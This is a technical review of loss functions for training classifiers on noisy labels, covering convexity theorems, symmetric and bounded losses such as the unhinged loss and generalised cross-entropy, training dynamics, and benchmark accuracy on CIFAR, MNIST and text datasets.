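Log loss is convex in the margin, which means that its graph never curves downwards. For a linear classifier, any local minimum of log loss is therefore also a global minimum. Expected-misclassification loss is not convex. Much of the debate about noise tolerance has been over whether a convex loss can achieve it.

*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) starts from a discouraging theorem that Long and Servedio proved in 2010 while studying boosting. Boosting builds a strong classifier by adding up many weak ones, usually by minimising a convex loss. The theorem applies to any smooth convex loss that never increases with the margin and tends to zero as the margin grows, which includes log loss. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a set of points that a linear classifier can separate with a clear margin,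 but for which the weights that minimise the loss on noisy labels misclassify half of the clean data.

Three distinct points are enough for random label errors to make a linear model trained with log loss misclassify half the data. Suppose a quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, 5γ) and half at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. All the true labels are positive, and the model has no intercept. With γ = 0.01 and 10% of the labels flipped, log loss is lowest at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8. The model's probabilities of a positive label are then 0.91, 0.72 and 0.46 at the three points, so it misclassifies the third.

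This is the leverage problem again. On clean labels, weights of 1,000 and 0 would give margins of 1,000, 10 and 10, and a tiny log loss. But the first point's input is a hundred times as large as the others' first coordinate, so with those weights each flipped label at that point would have a log loss of 1,000. The flipped labels keep the first weight down to 2.3, which adds only 0.023 to the scores of the other two points, so their classification depends mainly on the second weight. Raising that weight increases the second point's score five times as fast as it lowers the third's, and the third has only twice as many examples, so training raises it. Under expected-misclassification loss, weights of 1,000 and 0 have a noisy risk of almost exactly 0.1, the lowest possible.

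*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) responded to the 2010 theorem with a convex loss outside its scope, the "unhinged" loss 1 − m, where m is the margin. The loss is convex because it is a straight line, and symmetric because its values for the two labels, 1 − m and 1 + m, always add up to 2. The theorem does not apply because the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The total loss therefore has no minimum unless one restricts the size of the weights.

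With that restriction, the best weight vector points in the direction of the average input, with the sign of each negative example reversed. Flipping labels at random multiplies the length of this average by 1 − 2η but does not change its direction. A classifier trained with the unhinged loss therefore classifies all three points above correctly at any noise rate below 50%.

The unhinged loss tolerates uniform label noise without limiting the influence of outliers. A point with a margin of −13.8 has an unhinged loss of 14.8, slightly more than its log loss, and it always pulls on the margin with a weight of 1. An outlier therefore has at least as much influence as under log loss. Uniform noise still leaves the best classifier unchanged because well-classified points also keep a weight of 1, so the many correct labels outweigh the few wrong ones. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe this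 as one of two routes to robustness. The other is to reduce the pull of misclassified points, as expected-misclassification loss does.

A short argument shows that the unhinged loss has no real convex competitors among symmetric losses for two classes. If a loss is symmetric, its value for one label is a constant minus its value for the other. Both are convex, but a constant minus a convex function curves the other way, so the only possibility is a straight line. In June 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues extended the result to any number of classes. Up to a constant and a positive multiple, the only convex symmetric loss is

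(average of all the logits) − (logit of the recorded label)

The result assumes that the loss treats all classes alike, is not constant, and never rises when the logit of the recorded label does.

The same paper derives the multi-class unhinged loss from log loss by subtracting the average log loss over all K labels. Log loss is therefore the unhinged loss plus this average, which does not depend on the label and penalizes confident predictions. Uniform noise multiplies the expected unhinged loss by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), which is about 0.56 with ten classes and 40% noise, but leaves the penalty for confident predictions unchanged.

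That split also explains why van Rooyen and colleagues could prove that log loss becomes nearly noise-tolerant with a strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The penalty keeps every margin m close to zero, where log loss is almost the straight line ln 2 − m/2, so the best direction for the weights approaches that of the unhinged loss. According to the 2010 work, an L1 penalty, which uses the absolute values of the weights, does not make log loss noise-tolerant in this way.

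Long and Servedio objected that the unhinged loss can be noise-tolerant and still be useless. They moved the second of their three points to (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and the third to (γ, −2γ), keeping the same shares of the data and all labels positive. A linear classifier can still classify all three correctly, such as one with weights of 1 and 0. But minimizing the unhinged loss gives weights proportional to the average input, which is about (0.29, 0.20) when γ = 0.05. Using that average as the weights gives the third point a score of −0.006. The resulting classifier therefore misclassifies the third point, which makes up half of the data, even without noise, and noise makes it no worse.

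The objection is sound, because noise tolerance only compares the classifiers that the same loss selects with and without label noise. Even a loss that is zero for every prediction would be noise-tolerant. Expected-misclassification loss does better on these points if the weights can grow, since weights of 1,000 and 0 bring its risk close to zero. With small weights, it is also almost linear in the margin and fails in the same way. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

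Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the linear classifier causes this failure, although researchers had blamed the loss. They first show that the failure extends to proper losses that treat the two labels differently, for which accuracy can fall below 50%. They then show that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recover the best possible classifier with the same losses and noisy data. A decision tree needs only one step, because its first prediction is the overall share of positive labels. With 10% of labels flipped, that share is 0.9, so the tree correctly classifies every example as positive.

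This convincingly explains the failure in the 2010 example, but the example is an easy test for a richer model. Every true label is positive, so a model that ignores its input can get them all right. As van Rooyen and colleagues note, adding an intercept to the linear classifier is enough to give the problem a trivial solution. Mansour and colleagues warn against blaming only the model, since the failure occurs only with a particular combination of loss, algorithm and model.

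The theorem in the previous section shows that convex proper losses are not robust to label noise, meaning that noise can change the best reported probability. Noise tolerance is a different property that concerns only the accuracy of the predicted classes.

### When the choice of loss matters

The main objection to the case for symmetric losses is that they are unnecessary when the model is flexible enough. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent any function of the input, every classification-calibrated loss, including log loss, is noise-tolerant under uniform two-class noise. With unlimited data and 30% of labels flipped, such a model trained with log loss would estimate a true probability of 0.9 as 0.66, which is still above one half, so the predicted class stays the same. In the three-point example, an unrestricted model would output probabilities of 0.3, 0.3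 and 0.7 and classify every point correctly.

Noise still makes the right class harder to find from limited data. A true probability of 0.55 becomes 0.52, so its distance from one half shrinks to 0.4 times its original size. Telling which side of one half it is on then takes about 6.25 times as many labels (1/0.4²). Training with a symmetric loss still requires these extra labels, because the flips remove information from the labels.

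With unlimited data and uniform noise, the choice between the two losses changes the best classifier only if the model cannot output the noisy probabilities, as with the fixed slope and the missing intercept. Even then, the restriction causes misclassification only if the best fit under log loss moves some prediction across the boundary between classes. For example, a linear model with a free slope cannot output 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 at x = 5, 10 and 11, but its best fit still puts all three points on the correct side.

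Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a less restricted model needs more data to estimate. Keeping the simple model and using a non-convex loss makes the minimum harder to find and does not guarantee noise tolerance. They present evidence that some non-convex losses designed for noisy labels also fail with linear classifiers.

Deep networks are usually flexible enough for the objection to apply. But their training data is limited, so the symmetry theorem protects them less than it seems to. The theorem concerns the average over all the ways the labels could have flipped, and a training set contains only one of them. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong and a network can memorise every label. Its average expected-misclassification loss on that set can approach 0, while a network that predicts every true class with certainty has a loss of 0.4. Minimising the symmetric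 loss on the training set therefore favours memorising the errors, as minimising log loss does.

For simpler models, the equation for the noisy risk carries over to limited data. If a classifier's noisy risk is within ε of the minimum, its clean risk is within ε / (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) of the minimum. With ten classes, that limit is 1.8ε at 40% noise and 9ε at 80%. Ghosh and colleagues give a bound of the same form for the error rate. Such a bound is useful only if ε is small, which requires that a low loss on the noisy training set implies a low loss on new data with the same kind of noise. A network that has memorised its training labels does not meet this condition.

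If expected-misclassification loss protects such a network from wrong labels, the protection must come mainly from how training proceeds. When the network assigns a wrong label a probability close to zero, that label contributes almost no gradient under this loss, so training may well end before the network has learned it.

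## Slow training under expected misclassification, and the losses in between

When a network gives a label almost no probability, expected-misclassification loss produces almost no gradient, whether the label is wrong or the network has yet to learn it. At the start of training, nearly every correctly labelled example therefore produces almost no gradient, and the network learns slowly. Researchers have proposed many compromises between this loss and log loss as a result.

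### Slopes that vanish at both ends

Janocha and Czarnecki describe the problem in their Proposition 2. With two classes and a margin of m, the slope of expected-misclassification loss in m is

−exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m))²

This slope is the negative of the logit weight p(1 − p), so the loss is steepest at m = 0, where the slope is −1/4, and the slope approaches zero as m goes to ±∞. The loss curve is concave for misclassified points and convex for correctly classified ones, so the loss is neither convex nor concave in the weights of the last layer. The proposition also covers squared loss on probabilities.

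To estimate the slowdown roughly, suppose training moves a single example's margin directly, at a speed equal to its logit weight. The table shows how long the label probability then takes to reach 0.5, in arbitrary units.

| Starting label probability | Time under log loss | Time under expected-misclassification loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
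| 0.000001 | 14.8 | 1,000,027 |

In a real network, all examples share the same weights, so learning some dog photographs raises the probability of the label "dog" for others, until their own gradients are large enough to contribute to training. The probability of the label "cat" on a mislabelled dog photograph doesn't rise in this way, because most similar photographs have a different label. Training with expected-misclassification loss can therefore fit the right labels while mostly ignoring the wrong ones, but only if the network has already learned something.

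Janocha and Czarnecki trained networks with up to five hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They found that both expectation losses trained much more slowly than the others, and attributed this to the vanishing slopes. On CIFAR-10, squared loss on probabilities trained about as well as log loss, and expected-misclassification loss did significantly worse. But in a linear model on MNIST, squared loss gave the best results, with a test accuracy of 93%, although its slopes vanish there too. So vanishing slopes are not always harmful, and Janocha and Czarnecki say that the proposition is not definitive.

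### More classes, weaker start

An untrained network with k classes gives each label a probability p of about 1/k. Under expected-misclassification loss, the logit weight is p(1 − p), so it starts at about 0.09 with 10 classes, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. Under log loss, the weight is 1 − p and starts at about 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

Random variation in the starting logits makes matters slightly worse. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, work with the soft margin Δ, which is the logit of the recorded label minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. Applying the sigmoid function to Δ gives exactly p. If the starting logits are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average soft margin is approximately

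−ln(k − 1) − σ²/2 + (exp(σ²) − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With σ = 1, this is −2.6 for 10 classes and −5.1 for 100, which correspond to label probabilities of 0.07 and 0.006.

Raising the learning rate does not easily fix the slow start. With 100 classes, an example's weight grows from 0.01 to 0.25 as its label probability rises to 0.5, so a learning rate that suits the start of training could be 25 times too large later.

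Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured the effect on data with no added label noise. They trained the same type of network with log loss and with MAE, which is twice expected-misclassification loss. On CIFAR-10, training with MAE was much slower and produced a somewhat less accurate network. The gap was far larger on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The best test accuracy with MAE in 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) was 38.29%, while log loss reached 39.92% after seven.

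Small gradients cannot fully explain this result. Zhang and Sabuncu used Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so Adam would take almost the same steps if every gradient were 100 times smaller. But Adam can't correct the balance between examples. An example with a label probability of 0.2 has 160 times the logit weight of one at 0.001 under expected-misclassification loss, but slightly less weight than it under log loss. Training with expected-misclassification loss is therefore driven mostly by examples the network has already partly learned.

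### Losses as curricula

Zhang and Sabuncu instead attribute the slow training to MAE treating all examples equally, while log loss gives extra weight to difficult ones. This is true of the slope with respect to p, but Ou and Zhang object that it leaves out the effect of softmax, and that MAE in fact favours examples of medium difficulty. Ou and Zhang's account fits the evidence better because it predicts that the slow training gets worse with more classes.

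They show that any loss that depends only on p has the same gradient as −w × Δ, where w is the logit weight, which training treats as a constant. All such losses push an example's logits in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Each loss thus sets a curriculum, a plan for which examples to emphasise at each stage of training.

Ou and Zhang tested this account on clean labels. They rescaled every loss so that its largest possible weight was 1, then estimated the average size of the updates over a whole training run. On CIFAR-10, updates were about 11 times larger under log loss than under MAE, and test accuracy was about 92% or 93% with both. On CIFAR-100, updates were about 310 times larger under log loss, and test accuracy was 71.0% with log loss but only 9.9% with MAE. The network trained with MAE had failed to learn even the training images, where its accuracy was 10.3%.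 The learning rate falls towards zero during training, and the network's outputs for most examples had barely changed by the time it got there.

If a low starting weight is the cause, raising it should help. Ou and Zhang tried two ways of doing this. With E for the size of the average starting soft margin and τ for an adjustable setting, they replaced w(Δ) with one of

scaled: w(Δ × τ/E)

shifted: w(Δ + E − τ)

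An example at the average starting point then gets the weight w(−τ), however many classes there are. With 100 classes and τ = 2, its weight rises from 0.006 to 0.105.

On clean CIFAR-100, plain MAE reached 3.69% accuracy. Shifting raised this to 68.57% and scaling to 70.97%. Log loss scored 71.33% in earlier work with a similar set-up. These gains are strong evidence for their explanation, because shifting and scaling change only the weights.

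They also trained on subsets of WebVision, a large set of photographs collected by searching the web for class names, so some of its labels are wrong. With 400 classes, plain MAE reached 0.25% accuracy, the same as guessing. Log loss reached 70.16%, shifted MAE 47.32% and scaled MAE 71.87%, each in a single run.

Scaling probably works better because it widens the range of margins that get a substantial weight, while shifting only moves that range. In the case with τ = 2, a well-learned example with a soft margin of 5.1 has a weight of 0.105 after scaling but only 0.0003 after shifting. However, with more than two classes, the scaled loss is not symmetric, so the theorem on noise tolerance no longer covers it.

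### A family between the two losses

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a family of losses that they call generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

The loss (1 − p^q)/q equals expected-misclassification loss at q = 1. When q is close to 0, p^q is approximately 1 + q ln p, so the loss approaches log loss, −ln p, as q approaches 0. For any q above 0, the loss cannot exceed 1/q, which is about 1.43 at q = 0.7.

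The slope in p has size p^(q − 1). Multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the logit weight, p^q × (1 − p).

| Label probability p | q = 0 (log loss) | q = 0.7 | q = 1 (expected misclassification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.00006 | 0.000001 |

The weight is largest at p = q/(1 + q), or 0.41 for q = 0.7. At p = 0.01, roughly where training with 100 classes begins, the loss with q = 0.7 gives four times the weight of expected-misclassification loss but only 4% of the weight of log loss, so it is closer to expected-misclassification loss than one might expect from q = 0.7.

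These losses also fall between log loss and expected-misclassification loss in how much they encourage exaggerated probabilities. If the true probabilities are π_j, the expected loss is lowest when the reported probabilities are proportional to π_j^(1/(1 − q)). For the blurred photographs that show a dog 70% of the time, the best report at q = 0.7 is 0.94, compared with 0.7 under log loss and 1 under expected-misclassification loss. If the network has reached the best report, raising the reported probabilities to the power 1 − q and rescaling them to add up to 1 recovers the true probabilities.

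Only the member of the family with q = 1 is symmetric, but for every q above 0, the sum of the loss over the k labels is bounded. Zhang and Sabuncu prove that this sum lies between (k − k^(1 − q))/q and (k − 1)/q. With ten classes and q = 0.7, that is between 11.4 and 12.9. Under uniform noise, the width of this range limits how much the noise can raise the clean risk. In this example, at a noise rate of 40%, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk at most 0.11 above the minimum.

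In their tests on clean CIFAR-10, raising q slowed training and lowered the final accuracy. They chose q = 0.7 as a compromise for their later experiments and suggest tuning q on held-out data. The drop in accuracy on clean labels depends on such choices. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Negative Loss*, report 61.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 for this family and 71.1% for log loss. Ou and Zhang, who tuned the settings of each loss on CIFAR-100, report 70.1% for this family and 71.0% for log loss.

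### Ignoring examples below a threshold

Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a stricter version, which makes the loss constant whenever p is below a threshold c. Examples below the threshold then have no gradient. They set c at 0.5, so the network learns only from examples whose labels it already gives a probability of at least 0.5.

This rule would remove almost every example if it were applied from the start, because an untrained network with ten classes gives most labels a probability of about 0.1, which is below the threshold. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore trained on all the examples first, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. They then removed every example below the threshold and trained on the rest. Every ten epochs they recalculated the label probabilities for the full training set and selected again, so a removed example could return if the network had learned to recognise it from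 similar ones.

This method can completely remove the influence of wrong labels, but it also discards correctly labelled examples that are hard for the network to classify. That could be a serious drawback, because most of the ImageNet validation images that one standard network misclassified were not mislabelled. Zhang and Sabuncu expect their approach to work well when label probabilities separate right labels from wrong ones, which they say often happens with large datasets and flexible models.

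### Other ways to compromise

One alternative is to cut the series for log loss short, as Feng and colleagues do. After t terms, the logit weight is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^t)

For small p, this is about t × p, so each term adds about p to the weight of an unlearned example. Feng and colleagues used two terms on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100, which fits the idea that training with more classes requires larger example weights at the start.

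Another approach adds a reversed cross-entropy to log loss. Ordinary cross-entropy multiplies the recorded label's zeros and ones by the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, while the reversed version multiplies the predicted probabilities by the logarithms of the zeros and ones. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the method replaces it with a fixed number, −A. The reversed cross-entropy then equals A(1 − p), which is expected-misclassification loss multiplied by A. The combination, usually called symmetric cross-entropy, is therefore a weighted sum of the two losses in this report's title. It remains unbounded and is not a symmetric loss in the sense of the theorem.

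Partial Huberisation, from Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, uses log loss when p is above 1/τ and replaces it below that point with a straight line in p:

1 + ln τ − τ × p

The line has the same height and slope as log loss where they meet, and reaches 1 + ln τ at p = 0, so with τ = 10 the loss is at most about 3.3. The logit weight is 1 − p above the threshold, as under log loss, and τ × p(1 − p) below it.

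The table compares the logit weights of these losses.

| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Series with six terms | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.058 | 0.000006 |
| 10% log loss, 90% expected misclassification | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Partial Huberisation, τ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.00001 |
| Expected misclassification | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |

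Of the compromises in the table, only the weighted sum leaves an outlier with a substantial pull. It also leaves every unlearned example with at least 10% of the pull it would have under log loss, however low its label probability. In tests by Ye and colleagues on clean CIFAR-100, a weighted sum reached 70.8% accuracy, almost as high as log loss, while the shortened series reached 38.1% and partial Huberisation 33.9%.

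Those two low scores may be due as much to the training set-up as to the losses. Feng and colleagues used the same type of network on CIFAR-100 and got more than 58% with each loss, even with a fifth of the training labels wrong.

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) limits the size of the logits instead of changing the loss formula. If the norm of an example's logit vector exceeds a chosen limit, the method shrinks the vector to a fixed norm before applying softmax. The most probable class stays the same. Increasing the norm beyond the limit no longer changes the loss, so training can only change the vector's direction.

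Limiting the logits puts a ceiling on log loss but also a floor under it. If every logit must lie between −τ and τ, log loss with K classes lies between

ln(1 + (K − 1) × exp(−2τ)) and ln(1 + (K − 1) × exp(2τ))

With 100 classes and τ = 1, the loss ranges from 2.7 to 6.6, so even a perfectly learned example has a label probability of only 0.07. With τ = 5, the minimum falls to 0.004, but the maximum rises to 14.6, about the log loss of a label with a probability of one in two million. Wei and colleagues note that a very low τ can make the loss hard to minimise, and they choose τ by testing on held-out data.

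### Why ordinary gradient clipping is not enough

Many training programs already clip gradients, meaning that they shrink any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. Menon and colleagues show that clipping does not, in general, protect against wrong labels.

When a linear classifier trains on one example at a time and all inputs have the same length, clipping the gradient is the same as capping the logit weight. With a cap of 0.5, log loss stays the same for positive margins and becomes a straight line with a slope of −0.5 for negative ones. A point with a margin of −13.8 then has a loss of 7.6 instead of 13.8. But the loss still grows without limit, and the outlier's gradient is still as large as any other point's.

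The clipped loss also remains convex, so Menon and colleagues can use Long and Servedio's 2010 theorem to prove a limit on it. Uniform label noise can make the classifier that minimizes the clipped loss no better than guessing, even on some data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

This proof concerns a cap on the logit weight, which is the same as ordinary per-example gradient clipping only when inputs have equal lengths. Per-example clipping also limits the influence of an extreme input, so it may help more against leverage than the theorem suggests. But most programs clip the average gradient of a whole batch, which shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor and leaves an outlier's share unchanged.

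Partial Huberisation instead caps the slope in p, before the effect of softmax. Below the threshold, the slope in p stays at τ while softmax gets flatter as p falls, so the outlier's influence fades. Menon and colleagues prove that, under uniform noise, the best classifier for clean labels has a noisy risk within a fixed amount of the lowest possible. That amount can't be zero unless the loss is linear.

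The intermediate losses also partly preserve log loss's incentive to report the true probability. In a two-class problem with τ = 10, the best report is the true probability whenever that lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but it is 1 if the true probability is above 10/11.

### Normalised, asymmetric and symmetrised losses

Other researchers tried to fix the slow training while keeping the full guarantee of noise tolerance. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, 2020) divides a loss by the sum of its values over all possible labels. The normalised values add up to 1, so the loss is symmetric. However, a network trained with normalised log loss also learns too little, reaching only 29.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 in Ou and Zhang's tests. The loss's weights start high but shrink quickly as predictions become confident, because the sum in the denominator grows. MAE has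 the opposite problem, with weights that start low and peak later. Combining the two losses raised accuracy to 68.3%.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, argue that the symmetry condition is too strict. They replace it with a weaker one that suffices if, for every input, the right label is more likely than any particular wrong one and the network is flexible enough. But the two such losses that Ou and Zhang tested still have the factor p(1 − p) in their logit weights. On clean CIFAR-100, these losses reached 51.3% and 59.6% accuracy with well-chosen settings, but both stayed below 9% with poor ones.

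Ye and colleagues keep Ma's normalised log loss but replace the MAE added to it. To build the replacement, they give each class a score of A + ln p_j, where p_j is its predicted probability. A is 16.1, which makes the score zero at a probability of one in ten million, the lowest they allow. The new term is

1 − (score of the recorded class) / (sum of all the scores)

This term is symmetric, and it keeps falling long after an example is well learned. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally. The term is still 0.84, because it reaches zero only when the other nine probabilities have all fallen to the minimum. Well-learned examples, whose labels are more likely to be right, therefore continue to affect training.

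The combined loss, Active Negative Loss, reached 70.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, half a percentage point below log loss. But it requires tuning the weights of both terms, and it overfitted when most labels were wrong. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because concentrating on well-learned examples left too few to learn from. They countered the overfitting with an L1 penalty on the network's weights. The loss also does badly when labelling errors make some classes look more common than others, so they add a penalty that pushes the network to predict all classes equally often. This second penalty could do harm if some classes really are rarer.

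Lemire Paquin and colleagues start from the unhinged loss, which has a constant logit weight. One of their two new losses takes the family (1 − p^q)/q and subtracts the average over all labels. This makes it symmetric for every q, and it runs from the unhinged loss near q = 0 to the equivalent of MAE at q = 1. The other, α-MAE, is a weighted sum with K classes:

(1 − α) × (unhinged loss) + α × K × (1 − p)

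Multiplying by K removes the effect of the class count at the start. When all the logits are equal, both parts have a logit weight of 1 − 1/K, so with 100 classes the total is 0.99 for any α, the same as under log loss. As p approaches zero, the weight from the expected-misclassification part also approaches zero, leaving 0.99 × (1 − α). An outlier therefore still has some influence if α is below 1. If α is above 1, as in some of the settings they tried, the weight becomes negative and training lowers the label's probability further.

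Except at the MAE end, these losses have no lower bound, so training can reduce them forever by making the logits larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the logits, either to a fixed length for each example or to a standard spread across each batch. Which worked better depended on the loss and on how they lowered the learning rate.

The table shows test accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from two papers that used the same type of network and 200 epochs of training.

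| Loss | Ye and colleagues | Lemire Paquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| Expected misclassification (MAE) | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| (1 − p^q)/q | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Log loss plus reversed cross-entropy | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Active Negative Loss | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Unhinged loss | not tested | 74.7% |
| Symmetrised (1 − p^q)/q | not tested | 74.6% |
| α-MAE | not tested | 74.0% |

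Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the other group's code, and say the key difference was that they tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. Log loss scored six points higher in their paper than in the other group's. That difference is larger than the gap between log loss and any of the last four losses in the second column except Active Negative Loss. They also chose their settings for data with 80% wrong labels and reused them here, so the figures may understate what each loss can do on clean data.

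## Results from classifiers trained on wrong labels

On clean labels, log loss performs as well as or better than most other losses. When enough labels are wrong, bounded losses usually do better, but the gap depends heavily on the dataset, the network and the length of training. One bounded loss, expected-misclassification loss, does well on easy problems but often fails on hard ones.

### The first experiments

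Janocha and Czarnecki trained networks with zero to five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST. They used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step to discourage overfitting. They then ran two robustness tests.

In the first experiment, they added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the training images and recorded how quickly the trained networks' accuracy fell. Both expectation losses did very well. Margin-based losses such as hinge loss were usually slightly worse, and log loss was worse still. They explain this result with the remark about a single heavily misclassified point, which they introduce with "We believe".

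Outliers are a strange explanation for this result, because the noise was added after training, when the error surface could no longer affect the weights. For outliers to be responsible, a few hard digits would have had to shift the log-loss network's class boundaries during training, leaving many other digits too close to those boundaries. Janocha and Czarnecki could have tested this by removing the hardest digits and retraining, but they don't report doing so.

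In the second test, which is more relevant to wrong labels, they changed a growing share of the training labels and tracked accuracy on test images during training. The expectation and margin-based losses again held up well in deep networks, but in linear models log loss was more robust than the margin-based losses. They published both sets of results as curves, without numerical values.

The following year, Ghosh and colleagues reported accuracy figures for networks trained on two image datasets and four text datasets. They corrupted the training labels, tested on clean data, and averaged the results over six runs. The table shows accuracy without noise and with 60% uniform noise, or 30% for the film reviews, which have only two classes.

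| Dataset | Log loss, clean | Expected misclassification, clean | Log loss, noisy | Squared loss, noisy | Expected misclassification, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.4% | 99.2% | 58.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.1% | 78.1% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| RCV1 news stories | 91.3% | 87.3% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.1% | 88.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 73.5% |
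| Reuters newswire | 78.4% | 80.8% | 46.7% | 40.8% | 63.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 80.1% | 78.9% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 73.2% |

Expected-misclassification loss beat log loss on every noisy dataset, by 39 points on MNIST, but on RCV1 it did so only at high noise rates. At a noise rate of 30%, log loss was still ahead there, with 87.4% against 86.9%. More dropout also made log loss less sensitive to wrong labels.

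Squared loss on probabilities is more puzzling because it does about as well as expected-misclassification loss on the first three datasets, but no better than log loss, or worse, on the other three. Being bounded is evidently not enough to make a loss robust to wrong labels. On the film reviews, squared loss and log loss are within half a point of each other at both noise rates that Ghosh and colleagues tried. This fits the earlier calculation for two classes, in which squared loss gave an outlier the same share of the total pull as log loss did.

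The Newsgroups classifier has no hidden layer, so log loss can do badly even in a linear model. That model has 5,000 inputs and only 11,314 training documents, so it can easily fit individual labels. A linear model for MNIST has 784 inputs and 60,000 training images. This difference may explain why linear models trained with log loss looked more robust in Janocha and Czarnecki's experiments.

### Patterns first, errors later

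Fitting individual labels, right or wrong, is usually called memorisation. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that deep networks trained with standard methods can easily fit completely random labels, and that the usual precautions against overfitting don't prevent this, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts.

However, networks do not start by memorising. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data from different random starting weights. With real data, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With random inputs or random labels, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. The easy examples presumably share simple patterns that the network learns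 early.

When between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were replaced with random ones, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. Deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, also fit noise late when trained with squared error, so this order does not depend on log loss.

The choice of loss matters more after the peak. Suppose a network has learned the general patterns in a ten-class dataset with 40% uniform noise, but no individual labels. Under log loss, its best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class about 0.044. The gradients from similar images then cancel on average, but each mislabelled image still has a logit weight of 0.956. If any feature distinguishes that image from the others, training will use it to fit the wrong label.

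Under expected-misclassification loss, the best prediction gives the true class a probability close to 1. When that probability is 0.99, a wrong label has a probability and a logit weight of about 0.001. Memorising the wrong label would still lower the training loss, but the gradient in that direction is almost zero.

Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and measured the average probability it gave to the wrong labels. Under log loss, this probability stayed low at first and then rose quickly as the network overfitted. Under their intermediate loss, (1 − p^q)/q with q = 0.7, it stayed much lower.

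Preventing all memorisation would lower accuracy, because many datasets contain a large share of correctly labelled examples with features that occur only once. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) notes that a network has to memorise these examples to classify them correctly. Arpit and colleagues found that some methods slow the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network.

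### Stopping before the errors

If networks learn patterns before errors, one can also stop training before they learn the errors. In their main experiments, Zhang and Sabuncu set aside 10% of the noisy training data and reported test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on that 10%, so they needed no clean labels to choose the stopping point. In another experiment, they trained a smaller network for 100 epochs and reported its final accuracy. The table compares the results under 40% uniform noise.

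| Loss | CIFAR-10, best epoch | CIFAR-100, best epoch | CIFAR-10, last epoch, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 81.9% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Expected misclassification | 67.0% | 9.0% | 74.3% |
| (1 − p^q)/q, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, ignoring labels below 0.5 | 87.6% | 62.6% | 79.1% |

Expected-misclassification loss gives much lower accuracy than log loss at the best epoch, but its accuracy is 12 points higher at the last epoch. The networks differ, and the last-epoch figure for log loss comes from earlier work with the same set-up, so early stopping may not explain the whole reversal. But that explanation is consistent with Zhang and Sabuncu's training curves, in which accuracy under log loss rose to a high level and then fell.

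The choice of loss still matters with early stopping. At the best epoch, the intermediate loss beats log loss by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that, with the intermediate loss, the network has time to learn more useful features before it starts to overfit.

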